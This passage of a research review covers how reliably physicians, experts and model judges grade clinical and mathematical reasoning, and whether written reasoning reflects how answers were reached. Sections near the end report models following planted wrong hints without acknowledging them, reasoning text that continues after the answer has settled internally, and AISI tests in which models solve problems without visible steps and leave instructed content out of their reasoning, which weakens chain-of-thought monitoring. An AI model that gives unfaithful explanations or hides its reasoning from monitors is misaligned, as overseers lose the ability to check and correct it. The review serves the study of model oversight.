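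Attending physicians had earned full marks on only 28 of 80 answers to the same cases, and doctors in training on 16 of 72. Those scores came from an earlier study, and if its raters were stricter, that explains some of the gap. The two physicians in the newer study marked only the model's answers, with no doctors' answers mixed in to hide the source. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the first version of that study, reports that a third physician settled the final scores.

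The researchers did hide the source of the diagnoses for the 76 emergency patients. Two attending physicians and the two models each listed possible diagnoses at three points in a patient's care, and two other attending physicians rated the lists. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one rater chose "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The two raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. Hiding the source may not have caused the lower agreement, since these lists also varied more in quality and were based on unedited hospital records.

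Graders agreed less on the six diagnostic cases when the answers were more alike in quality. The cases came from an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which three graders marked answers written mostly by physicians and reached a kappa of 0.66. On o1-preview's six answers, which typically earned 95% to 100% of the points, kappa was 0.42. The difference could be chance with so few answers, but kappa would also be expected to fall when answers differ so little in quality.

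Some cases are also harder to grade than others. The five management cases came from another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, where kappa among three graders ranged from 0.58 on one case to 0.90 on another.

### When almost every answer scores well

The choice of agreement statistic also matters more when marks are high. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, six evaluators scored the clinical reasoning of two early models, mostly at the top of a five-point scale. The study reports Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2, which correct for chance agreement in different ways. When most marks are the same, alpha drops sharply, as kappa does, while AC2 assumes much less chance agreement.

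| | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reasoning | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4's reasoning | 0.225 | 0.924 |

The evaluators agreed far more about ChatGPT than about GPT-4 on the measure in the first column, but more about GPT-4 on the measure in the second. GPT-4 received fewer low marks, so its evaluators rarely differed by much, but they also rarely picked out the same weak answers. The second column is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the answers are generally acceptable, but GPT-4's result in the first should concern anyone who wants to find the bad ones.

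Text written by models seems to score near the top of the Revised-IDEA scale. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports 1,008 scores on an adapted version, applied to the full reasoning traces of 17 models. The average was 8.22 out of 10, and 91% reached the 6-point threshold for high-quality reasoning, compared with 53% of the real notes in New York. Models with higher scores tended to diagnose more accurately (a correlation of 0.56), with exceptions such as GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that averaged 8.90 for its reasoning but had below-median accuracy (56.4%).

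Revised-IDEA gives points for an explicit ranking and for objective findings that support it. A language model can easily include both in every answer, but a tired doctor writing a note at night may leave them out. Jiang and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet established how reliable the tool is on models' text. The kappa of 0.89 doesn't establish this, because a reliability study needs answers that range from poor to excellent.

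The same three researchers have since drafted an alternative, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026). It has seven areas, including factual accuracy, the reasoning process, uncertainty and safety. A rater scores each from 1 to 5 and separately flags any error that could endanger the patient, so that a good total can't hide it. The researchers use the word "expressed" because the rubric covers only what a response shows, not how the model produced it. Nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when they use it. The researchers advise anyone running such a test to finalize the wording first and use answers that no one has scored before, which would avoid the uncertainty over how much the New York panel gained from its shared practice.

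### Thousands of yes-or-no judgements

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, splits grading into much smaller decisions. A physician reads a health conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, then decides whether the reply meets the criterion. The criteria cover the reply's content, such as whether it asks for missing information, so they test the reasoning only indirectly.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. For nearly all the replies, two physicians judged each criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Since physicians said "yes" to 77% of the items, two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their 77.5% agreement therefore gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

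A Japanese adaptation, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), found slightly lower raw agreement but a higher kappa. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. This implies chance agreement of about 50%, as it would be if each physician said "yes" about half the time. Disagreements on single items also affected the total scores for each case, which differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks.

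Borgohain and Mariathas also broke down the variation in the yes-or-no marks by source. Differences in how lenient physicians were overall accounted for 2.4%, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained. They interpret this remainder as inconsistency in judging particular cases. But their analysis doesn't account separately for the quality of the reply, so a reply that both physicians rightly fail also adds to the remainder. Based on the disagreement rate, roughly 21 of the 81.8 percentage points would reflect differences between replies that the physicians agreed on, and roughly 61 would reflect disagreement.

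Harsh and lenient graders are not the main problem in HealthBench, where discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. In PLAB2, the exam for doctors trained abroad, differences between examiners made up 15.9% of the variation. Correcting for strictness helps exam boards, but it would do very little for HealthBench.

Missing information had a larger effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the uncertainty came from gaps in medical knowledge, they disagreed in only 13.4%. This suggests that physicians can agree on how a model should handle a hard question if the wording is clear and they have enough context. Clearer wording and fuller context could therefore reduce disagreement, but only modestly, since these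 categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### What a low rater share means

A study at an eye hospital in Shenzhen shows that figures like the 2.4% are easy to misread. In *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making* (Zhuang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), seven senior attending physicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans for 30 patients on a five-point scale. These came from three doctors in training, GPT-4o, and a system that combined GPT-4o with a reasoning model and a library of guidelines. The physicians saw them in random order without knowing the source.

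Differences between raters accounted for about 8% of the variation in marks for diagnoses, and differences between cases for 28%. For treatment plans, the shares were 10% and 21%. The 8% shows only that no rater was much harsher overall than the others, though Zhuang and colleagues take it as a sign of low disagreement. Two equally strict physicians could still disagree about every answer, as the Canadian examiners who marked physical therapists sometimes did. The remaining 64% for diagnoses doesn't measure disagreement either, because the statistical method fixes the leftover variation at a set size and measures the other two shares against it.

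The 28% means that diagnoses for some patients got lower marks no matter who made them. GPT-4o, for instance, got a 1 or a 2 in 19 of 21 ratings (90%) on rare diseases, compared with 17% of ratings on common ones. But those 21 ratings cover only three patients, and adding more raters would not show how the model handles other patients. A test of a model therefore needs many cases, as a test of a doctor does.

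### Marking against an expert's answer

Raters can also compare a model's reasoning with steps that an expert has written beforehand. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. Ten medical professionals then checked which of those steps appeared in the explanations of 12 models. Each model's score is the share of the expert steps that it covered.

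Checking for a listed step is much easier than judging an argument from scratch, but it can score flawed reasoning above sound reasoning. Suppose the experts list five steps. One model covers four of them but adds a false claim about a drug's safety. Another reaches the right answer by a sound route that includes only two of the listed steps. The first scores 0.8 and the second 0.4, because the formula doesn't penalise false additions or reward sound steps that aren't on the list.

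More accurate models did not always get higher marks for reasoning. OpenAI's o3 answered 69% of the questions correctly but scored lower for reasoning than Google's MedGemma-27B, which answered 38% correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can reach a wrong answer after several sound steps, or a right answer through faulty ones. o3 may also have scored lower because it wrote down fewer of the expected steps. The scores don't show whether a model skipped a step or only left it out of its explanation, and Revised-IDEA has the same limitation with doctors' notes.

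In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three senior surgeons write 15 realistic problems with reference answers. Five other surgeons first graded five models' answers without seeing the reference answers or knowing which model had written what. They used ten yes-or-no criteria, such as patient safety and freedom from invented facts. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.08. It rose to only 0.13 after they read the reference answers and could change their marks. A heavy imbalance between "yes" and "no" marks can lower kappa, but it can't fully explain such low figures, because the surgeons said "yes" only about half the time on patient safety.

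When the surgeons revised their marks, they withdrew approval in 7.6% of their 3,750 judgements and granted it in 2.6%. They made the most changes on patient safety and invented facts (14.9% each) and very few on whether the model had understood the problem (0.8%). Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had been too ready to accept reasoning that sounded right. That is plausible, and worrying because the changes were concentrated where mistakes do the most harm. But the reference answers were also just other surgeons' views. Given how much the five specialists disagreed, some may have changed their marks because they deferred to a colleague's preference rather than because they noticed an error.

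Specialist questions don't always produce such disagreement. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, experts who did not know the source graded models' advice about blood-thinning drugs around the time of surgery. Their kappas ranged from 0.39 to 1.00 across topics, with perfect agreement on when to stop a drug. Only 12 of 1,903 pairs of marks fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. Doctors have detailed guidelines on stopping these drugs, whereas a complicated heart operation may allow several defensible plans. The surgeons' low kappa may therefore be due more to the questions than to the surgeons.

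### Models that answer too strongly

Comparing a model's answers with an expert panel's avoids having to judge the model's text. Jiang and colleagues report that McCoy and others (2025) gave ten models 750 items from script concordance tests. The models scored substantially lower on these than on multiple-choice exams. They chose the extreme ratings, −2 and +2, too often and rarely chose 0. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to reason at length may encourage them to commit too early.

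The scoring probably explains part of the result. The test favours cautious answers, as Lineberry and colleagues found with human candidates. In the invented headache item, a model that answered "much less likely" would score 0.33, while one that answered "less likely" would score 1, even if both counted the old headaches as evidence against bleeding. A low score could therefore reflect overconfidence, a different interpretation of "much", or real misjudgement of the evidence. To separate these explanations, researchers could score only the direction of each answer and check whether the models still score lower than the doctors.

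### Labelling steps in mathematics

A disputed diagnosis may never have a clear answer, but a wrong line of algebra usually does. Researchers at OpenAI relied on this for the best-known collection of step labels, PRM800K, which Lightman and others described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems for school students. People gave each step one of three labels:

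- Positive: the step is correct and reasonable.
- Negative: the step is wrong or unreasonable.
- Neutral: the step is ambiguous, for example because it is technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

The third label let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat doubtful steps. OpenAI screened the labellers with trial questions and used further questions to check their work. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have made them favour its method over others.

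Showing labellers the correct answer raises the same concern as telling a medical reviewer how the patient fared. The researchers also mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, because those improved their scoring model the most. A labeller who compared the two answers usually knew that the solution contained an error and only had to find it. That should make labellers better at catching mistakes, but it may also lead them to fault an unusual step that is sound. There is less scope for this bias than in medicine, because a labeller can redo the calculation, whereas no one can repeat a patient's first visit without knowing about the clot. Researchers could measure the remaining bias by giving two groups the same solutions and showing the answer to only one.

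Errors that carry forward also make later steps hard to grade. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from the previous line but leads to a wrong answer, so one rater could reasonably pass that step and another could fail it.

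For most of PRM800K, labellers avoided this problem by stopping at the first negative step. In ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of 3,400 test cases built mainly from competition problems, experts likewise marked only the earliest error in each solution. This gives raters a single location to agree on, which the Dutch internists who reviewed hospital records did not have. However, the labels don't cover anything after the first mistake, including whether the model corrects it.

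### Near-perfect agreement on code

Some of the highest agreement in these studies comes from programming. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three experts label whether a model's reasoning about code was correct. The model was either explaining what the code did or deciding whether it contained a bug. Before any discussion, kappa was 0.91 for the 139 explanations and 0.95 for the 252 bug decisions. The experts had to settle disagreements on only 6 of the explanations and 9 of the bug decisions.

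A ceiling effect doesn't explain these figures either, because the experts judged the reasoning faulty in 27 of the explanations and 99 of the bug decisions, which left plenty of room for disagreement. Agreement may have been easier because raters can follow what a program would do, and because they gave a single verdict on the whole chain instead of marking each step. But the three experts had also written the guidelines together, which gave them the same advantage as the medical panels that designed their own forms. New raters would probably agree less, though their agreement would have to be much lower to fall to the levels common in medicine.

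Li and colleagues built their collection partly because a model can explain a program wrongly and still write code that works, and tests of coding ability usually check only whether the code works.

### Why long chains are hard to check

Step labels work best when a solution is short enough to read carefully. Newer reasoning models often write chains with dozens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred. Before building software to help with this, Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to read a chain that contained errors, find the wrong steps and explain what had caused them. The users described several difficulties:

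- Length and repetition made it hard to keep the argument in mind. One user complained that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier".
- The chain doubled back. When the model corrected itself or tried another approach, users lost track of which conclusions still depended on which assumptions.
- Users could not check facts from the chain alone, so they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

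They also focused on different things. One first checked whether the overall plan made sense, another started with the key assumptions, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Raters who check different things will find different errors even if they share a standard. Nine people and one example are too few to show how often this happens or how many errors each approach misses.

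Self-correction also makes reasoning harder to label. Suppose a model makes a false claim in step 12 and withdraws it in step 30. A rater who marks the earliest error would fail the chain at step 12, while a rater who judges whether the overall argument is sound would pass it. Medical teachers would usually praise a trainee who considered a wrong diagnosis and then ruled it out. Whoever writes the labelling guide has to choose between these standards before agreement between raters means much.

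Chen and colleagues built software that breaks a chain of reasoning into steps and maps which ones depend on which. It checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It flags a claim when the sources for it conflict or are missing, so some warnings will be false and a person still has to make the final decision.

### Models as judges

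Expert marking is slow, so developers increasingly have one model mark another's reasoning. The human ratings for MedThink-Bench took an average of about 62 hours, compared with about 5 hours for a model. How well model marking works depends heavily on whether the judge is given experts' reasoning steps. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini these steps, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.68 to 0.87, compared with only 0.01 to 0.27 without them. Without the steps, its scores were also far too high, between 0.82 and 0.91 for every model, while the human scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

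Markers at the International Mathematical Olympiad give each solution up to 7 points, so they must decide how much an incomplete argument is worth as well as whether each line is valid. *Rethinking LLM Judges* compared five models' grades with human grades on solutions from the Olympiad and the Putnam, a North American university competition. Telling the model to compare the solution with a reference answer was the most consistently successful method, ranking in the top three for all five models and first for three. More elaborate methods, such as having models debate the grade, did worse than simpler ones.

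A model judge can't safely rely on a reference answer it wrote itself. Li and colleagues examined several automatic judges of code reasoning, including one that compared each chain of reasoning with its own answer. In 97% of the mistakes this caused, the judge accepted faulty reasoning, probably because its own answer often contained the same error. Given one correct chain and one faulty one, a plain model judge scored the correct one higher only 50% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that could search the web for evidence and took account of ambiguous questions did so 64% to 72% of the time. These judges ran on GPT-4o-mini, so current models may do much better, but the human experts agreed almost perfectly on similar material.

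Reports on model judges often overstate their reliability. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Norman and others of 21 judge models and about half a million judgements. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. If a developer reports 80% agreement, a gap of that size would put kappa between 0.39 and 0.47. The ranking of the judges also changed substantially between sets of tasks. The order of the answers strongly influenced some judges that gave nearly the same verdict each time, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem.

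Agreement between human experts is also a poor upper limit to aim for. HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another study that found an intraclass correlation of 0.47 for a panel of models and 0.43 between clinicians, and they attribute the difference to the models' greater consistency, not to better judgement. A model judge may also favour models from its own developer. *JHealthBench-L* guards against this by reporting a second grader's ranking whenever the judge and the model being tested come from the same company.

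### Proofs that a computer can check

No one has to judge the steps of a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language in which every inference must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, because a computer checks each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any panel of experts could read. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof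 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

This kind of computer checking avoids most of the problems with human raters, such as fatigue, a preference for fluent writing, and leniency toward a proof that follows a bad one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. To do that, they only have to read the statement and the definitions behind it rather than all 17 million lines.

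Clinical reasoning has no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker used in mathematics. The strength of an inference like "Pneumonia is less likely because he has no fever" depends on how often pneumonia occurs without fever in similar patients, not on fixed rules of deduction. A logic program could confirm that a conclusion follows from stated premises, but a physician would still have to judge the premises. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only the finished proof, not the text a model writes while searching for one or whether that text reflects how the model found it.

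## Does written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Written reasoning often shows only part of how the answer was reached, or none of it. Examiners and raters see only a report of the reasoning, and both people and language models can write a convincing report that leaves out what led to the answer. Psychologists have documented this in people since the 1970s. Researchers can test it more directly in models by changing the question or deleting a sentence from the written reasoning, then running the model again.

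Written reasoning raises two separate questions: whether the text is sound, and whether it produced the answer. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses a blood clot in the lungs and then explains the diagnosis in a note:

| | The stated reasons led to the diagnosis | Something else led to the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sound note | The doctor noticed a swollen calf and recent surgery, suspected a clot, and wrote that down | A colleague suggested a clot, and the doctor then found the calf and the surgery in the chart and cited them |
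| Unsound note | The doctor wrongly believed that a normal chest X-ray proves a clot, and wrote that down | A colleague suggested a clot, and the doctor added the mistaken X-ray argument afterwards |

The columns differ in faithfulness, and the two notes in each row could be word for word the same. An examiner who knows medicine can tell the rows apart, but nothing in the notes distinguishes the columns.

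### People explaining their own choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe the processes behind their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

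Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When Maier casually set a cord swinging, many people solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their judgements by applying a general theory of what usually causes such judgements. Outside observers who only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as the participants. This makes reasoning harder to grade. An examiner probably has the same theory of how doctors reach a diagnosis as the doctor does, so a mistaken account can seem right to both.

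Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how the researcher asks for it. People who think aloud while working on a problem can accurately report what they are attending to, and doing so generally doesn't change how they solve it. People asked afterwards why they did something may no longer remember the reason, so they infer one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were asked afterwards. The two sides disagreed about how much people can report in the moment, but both expected later explanations to be inaccurate.

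A doctor's note usually explains a decision the doctor has already made, at least provisionally. Its main purpose is to tell colleagues what to do and why, so the doctor has little reason to record a diagnosis that seemed likely only briefly. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, the Canadian teachers who thought aloud while solving cases gave better evidence of their reasoning than the German students who justified their diagnoses afterwards. But people thinking aloud can't report steps they aren't aware of, which may include much of how an experienced doctor recognises a familiar disease.

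Some scoring sheets depend heavily on honest self-report. The Assessment of Reasoning Tool, for example, marks trainees' awareness of their own thinking. Jiang and colleagues point out that this works only if trainees sincerely describe their doubts and changes of mind. A note can still be useful if it doesn't accurately record how its writer reached a diagnosis, because a colleague who takes over the patient mostly needs to know whether the evidence supports that diagnosis.

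### Following a hint without mentioning it

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a test like Maier's on models. They gave three models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and asked for an answer to each with two to four sentences of reasoning. They then repeated the questions with an added line naming a wrong option as correct.

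| | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned relying on the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 0% |

The last column comes from a search for set phrases, so it may miss subtle acknowledgements. Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

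Following the hint can be reasonable, because the user might know the answer. The problem for a grader is that an explanation can argue from the patient's symptoms for an answer that came from the hint. But these short explanations are more like a doctor's note than thinking aloud, and the study did not examine the separate text in which ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can work through a problem before they reply.

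A subtler cue had little effect on the models. After the researchers showed them three examples in which the answer was always option B, the models wrongly chose B on at most 2% of the questions that followed.

### Removing the evidence for a step

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the steps in an explanation mattered to the answer. Each model gave up to five steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps, which they took as a sign that the explanations were often rationalisations.

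This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers removed a phrase from the question, not a step from the model's reasoning. One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disorder. Removing "recurrent bacterial infections" still leaves the hair, the blood cells and a later mention of his infections. A good doctor would also keep the same diagnosis without that phrase. As Jiang and colleagues note, this kind of test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeated information found elsewhere.

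Removing evidence did more harm than good for ChatGPT-5, whose accuracy fell slightly from 92% to 90%. Removals spoiled a correct answer 5% of the time and rescued a wrong one 31% of the time, but the model had initially answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 wrongly. Averaged over the 100 questions, that is about 4.6 answers spoiled (92 × 0.05) and 2.5 rescued (8 × 0.31). Afolabi and colleagues say that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they are comparing percentages of groups of very different sizes.

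*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations for correct answers often scored lower on causal faithfulness than explanations for incorrect ones. The same problem may explain this result. A question that is easy for a model may contain several clues that each point to the answer, so removing any one of them makes little difference.

### Can readers tell which sentence mattered?

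Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted sentences from the reasoning itself and asked whether readers could tell which deletions had an effect. They used the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while solving grade-school mathematics problems. They built each question in four steps:

1. They chose a target sentence in the reasoning.
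2. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model's settings removed randomness, so any change came from the deletion.
3. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. If they differed greatly, the target depended on the deleted sentence.
4. They showed readers four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when deleted. Readers had to pick that one, with the opening of the rewritten target as a hint.

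Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 of these questions. They averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor familiarity with such texts made a detectable difference.

Pooling the readers' answers helped somewhat. On the 25 questions where at least half the readers agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time. The study's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions, because 10 right answers make 40% and 11 make 44%.

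One question, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, shows why the task is so hard. The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to discuss what to calculate first. Most people would expect the target to depend on the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but deleting that one made no real difference because the model could still read the distance in the problem. In another problem, the model found the price of 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Whether it paused to check depended on its opening words, "Okay, let's see."

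The test therefore measures what caused the model to write a particular sentence at a particular point. It doesn't measure whether the final answer depended on that sentence or whether the reasoning was sound. A reader can check that nine sprints of 60 metres make 540 metres without knowing what prompted the model to write the calculation. The 29% is evidence that ordinary readers can't reconstruct how such a text was produced, but it provides little evidence about how well they would grade it.

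Experts might also do better. Levy and colleagues suggest that skill in logic would not help, but they did not recruit experts. Someone who studies these models could learn that filler phrases often influence what comes next. Readers' scores varied by model, from 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts to 21% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, so readers weren't just guessing and seem to have shared a mistaken idea of how those texts worked.

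### How much a step changes the odds

For a grader, it would be more useful to know whether a step affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model just before a step and letting it finish the problem many times, usually 50. They counted how often it reached its original answer, then did the same from just after the step:

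importance of a step = chance of reaching the answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to check its work, both times with a sentence that began "Alternatively, maybe". The first check did not change the chance of reaching its final answer. In the second, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, which raised the chance from about 52% (26 of 50 attempts continued from before the check) to about 94% (47 of 50 continued from after it).

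A step can score zero on this measure and still be essential. If the model has to add two numbers and gets the sum right on every attempt, writing it down won't change the model's odds of solving the problem, even though it would fail without the sum. The measure identifies points where the solution could have gone differently. These were fairly rare, and solutions to easy problems were less likely to contain any.

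Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the important steps by reading the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurement noise allowed. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers, but recovered only a small part of the information on those with right answers. Because the judges were models, these results don't show how well a mathematician would do. A mathematician who reworked the geometry could at least see that the second check had found a real mistake.

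### When the answer comes before the argument

The answer may also form inside the model before it appears in the text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it favoured the correct answer at each step, then compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had already settled while deliberation continued in the text. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers.

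Text that follows an early answer can still be real reasoning. An experienced doctor may suspect a clot within a minute and spend the next ten checking, and this method would count much of that checking as a mismatch. The 61.9% is also an average of results that ranged from 4% to 92%, depending on the model and the problems. It would be a mistake to apply it to medical cases, which the study did not include as a separate category.

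### Right answers with invalid steps

A text can also be unsound even though the answer is right. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial arithmetic problems in which a program knows exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained a very small model only on valid solutions that needed up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems. For each length, they tested 4,096 problems:

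| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid solutions to the hardest problems, 384 (51%) contained no mistake that a reader could find without going back to the problem. Their arithmetic was right, but almost all of them used the wrong quantity in a step. For example, suppose a marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. A solution that adds 18 to the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, still gets the right number of organs per manatee, so a rater who checked only the sums would pass it.

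Some of the correct answers were probably luck. The problems used a kind of arithmetic in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged solutions. In one case, roughly the first 30% of the sentences were scrambled, and the model began its own solutions with similar gibberish. None of its solutions was valid as a whole, so no grader could have passed them, but writing them clearly helped the model. It answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no steps.

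Another model learned from solutions that belonged to unrelated problems. It answered 82% of the problems in the training range correctly, though the steps it wrote had nothing to do with them. The model that wrote no steps answered 88% correctly in the same range, so the irrelevant steps evidently didn't help.

These results show that a model can benefit from unsound reasoning and fail to benefit from sound reasoning. They don't show how often this happens in current models, which are much larger and train on ordinary language. Puduppully and colleagues also stress that an invalid solution doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that they did not measure faithfulness.

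### Hard problems without visible steps

A model that must write out its steps to solve a problem is less able to hide how it reached the answer. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it. This is somewhat reassuring for hard problems, but only while models still need the text to solve them.

Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how AI models reach their answers. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The researchers found that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

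凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Models that AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

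Mathematics problems are a poor guide to how much a model can do in medicine without writing out its reasoning. But if the ability carries over, a model could answer many exam cases before writing any explanation, since examiners often allow candidates only eight or ten minutes per case.

Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring, even when it is incomplete. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one model to review another's actions and reasoning text, so that they can stop it before it causes harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, acknowledge that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but consider it promising enough to use alongside other safety methods. A written plan to cheat is good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is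 wrong.

### Changing the case instead of reading the explanation

Finding out what an answer depended on requires changing the case and checking whether the answer changes too. Jiang and colleagues recommend doing this as a separate experiment, because a scoring sheet cannot measure faithfulness from the text alone. They describe MamaBench, which contains 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. A model that gives both cases the same diagnosis has failed to use that detail properly, even if its explanation emphasizes it.

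Examiners can also test people's reasoning by changing details of a case. In the Australian osteopathy exam, examiners asked students what would change if the patient were older or of the other sex. This tests whether students know that age matters, but their reply is another explanation, which may not reflect how they reached their diagnosis. Giving some students the older patient from the start would show whether age changes their diagnoses. A changed diagnosis would show only that age played a part, and the other reasons a student gave could still be wrong.

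## What does the evidence from medicine imply for training models on their reasoning steps?

Developers who train models on judgements of their reasoning steps should worry most about mistakes that their raters share. Random disagreement largely averages out over many labels, but a shared preference, such as a liking for long and thorough answers, remains, and training can turn a slight preference among raters into a dominant habit in the model. Few experiments have tested this directly on step labels, so much of the argument has to combine medical findings with experiments that trained models on judgements of whole answers.

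### The case for grading steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation. Their first reason was that some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, don't produce outcomes in time to learn from them. Their second was that a capable enough system will eventually find ways to raise an outcome measure without achieving what it is meant to track, perhaps by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. They pointed out that people already trust some things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

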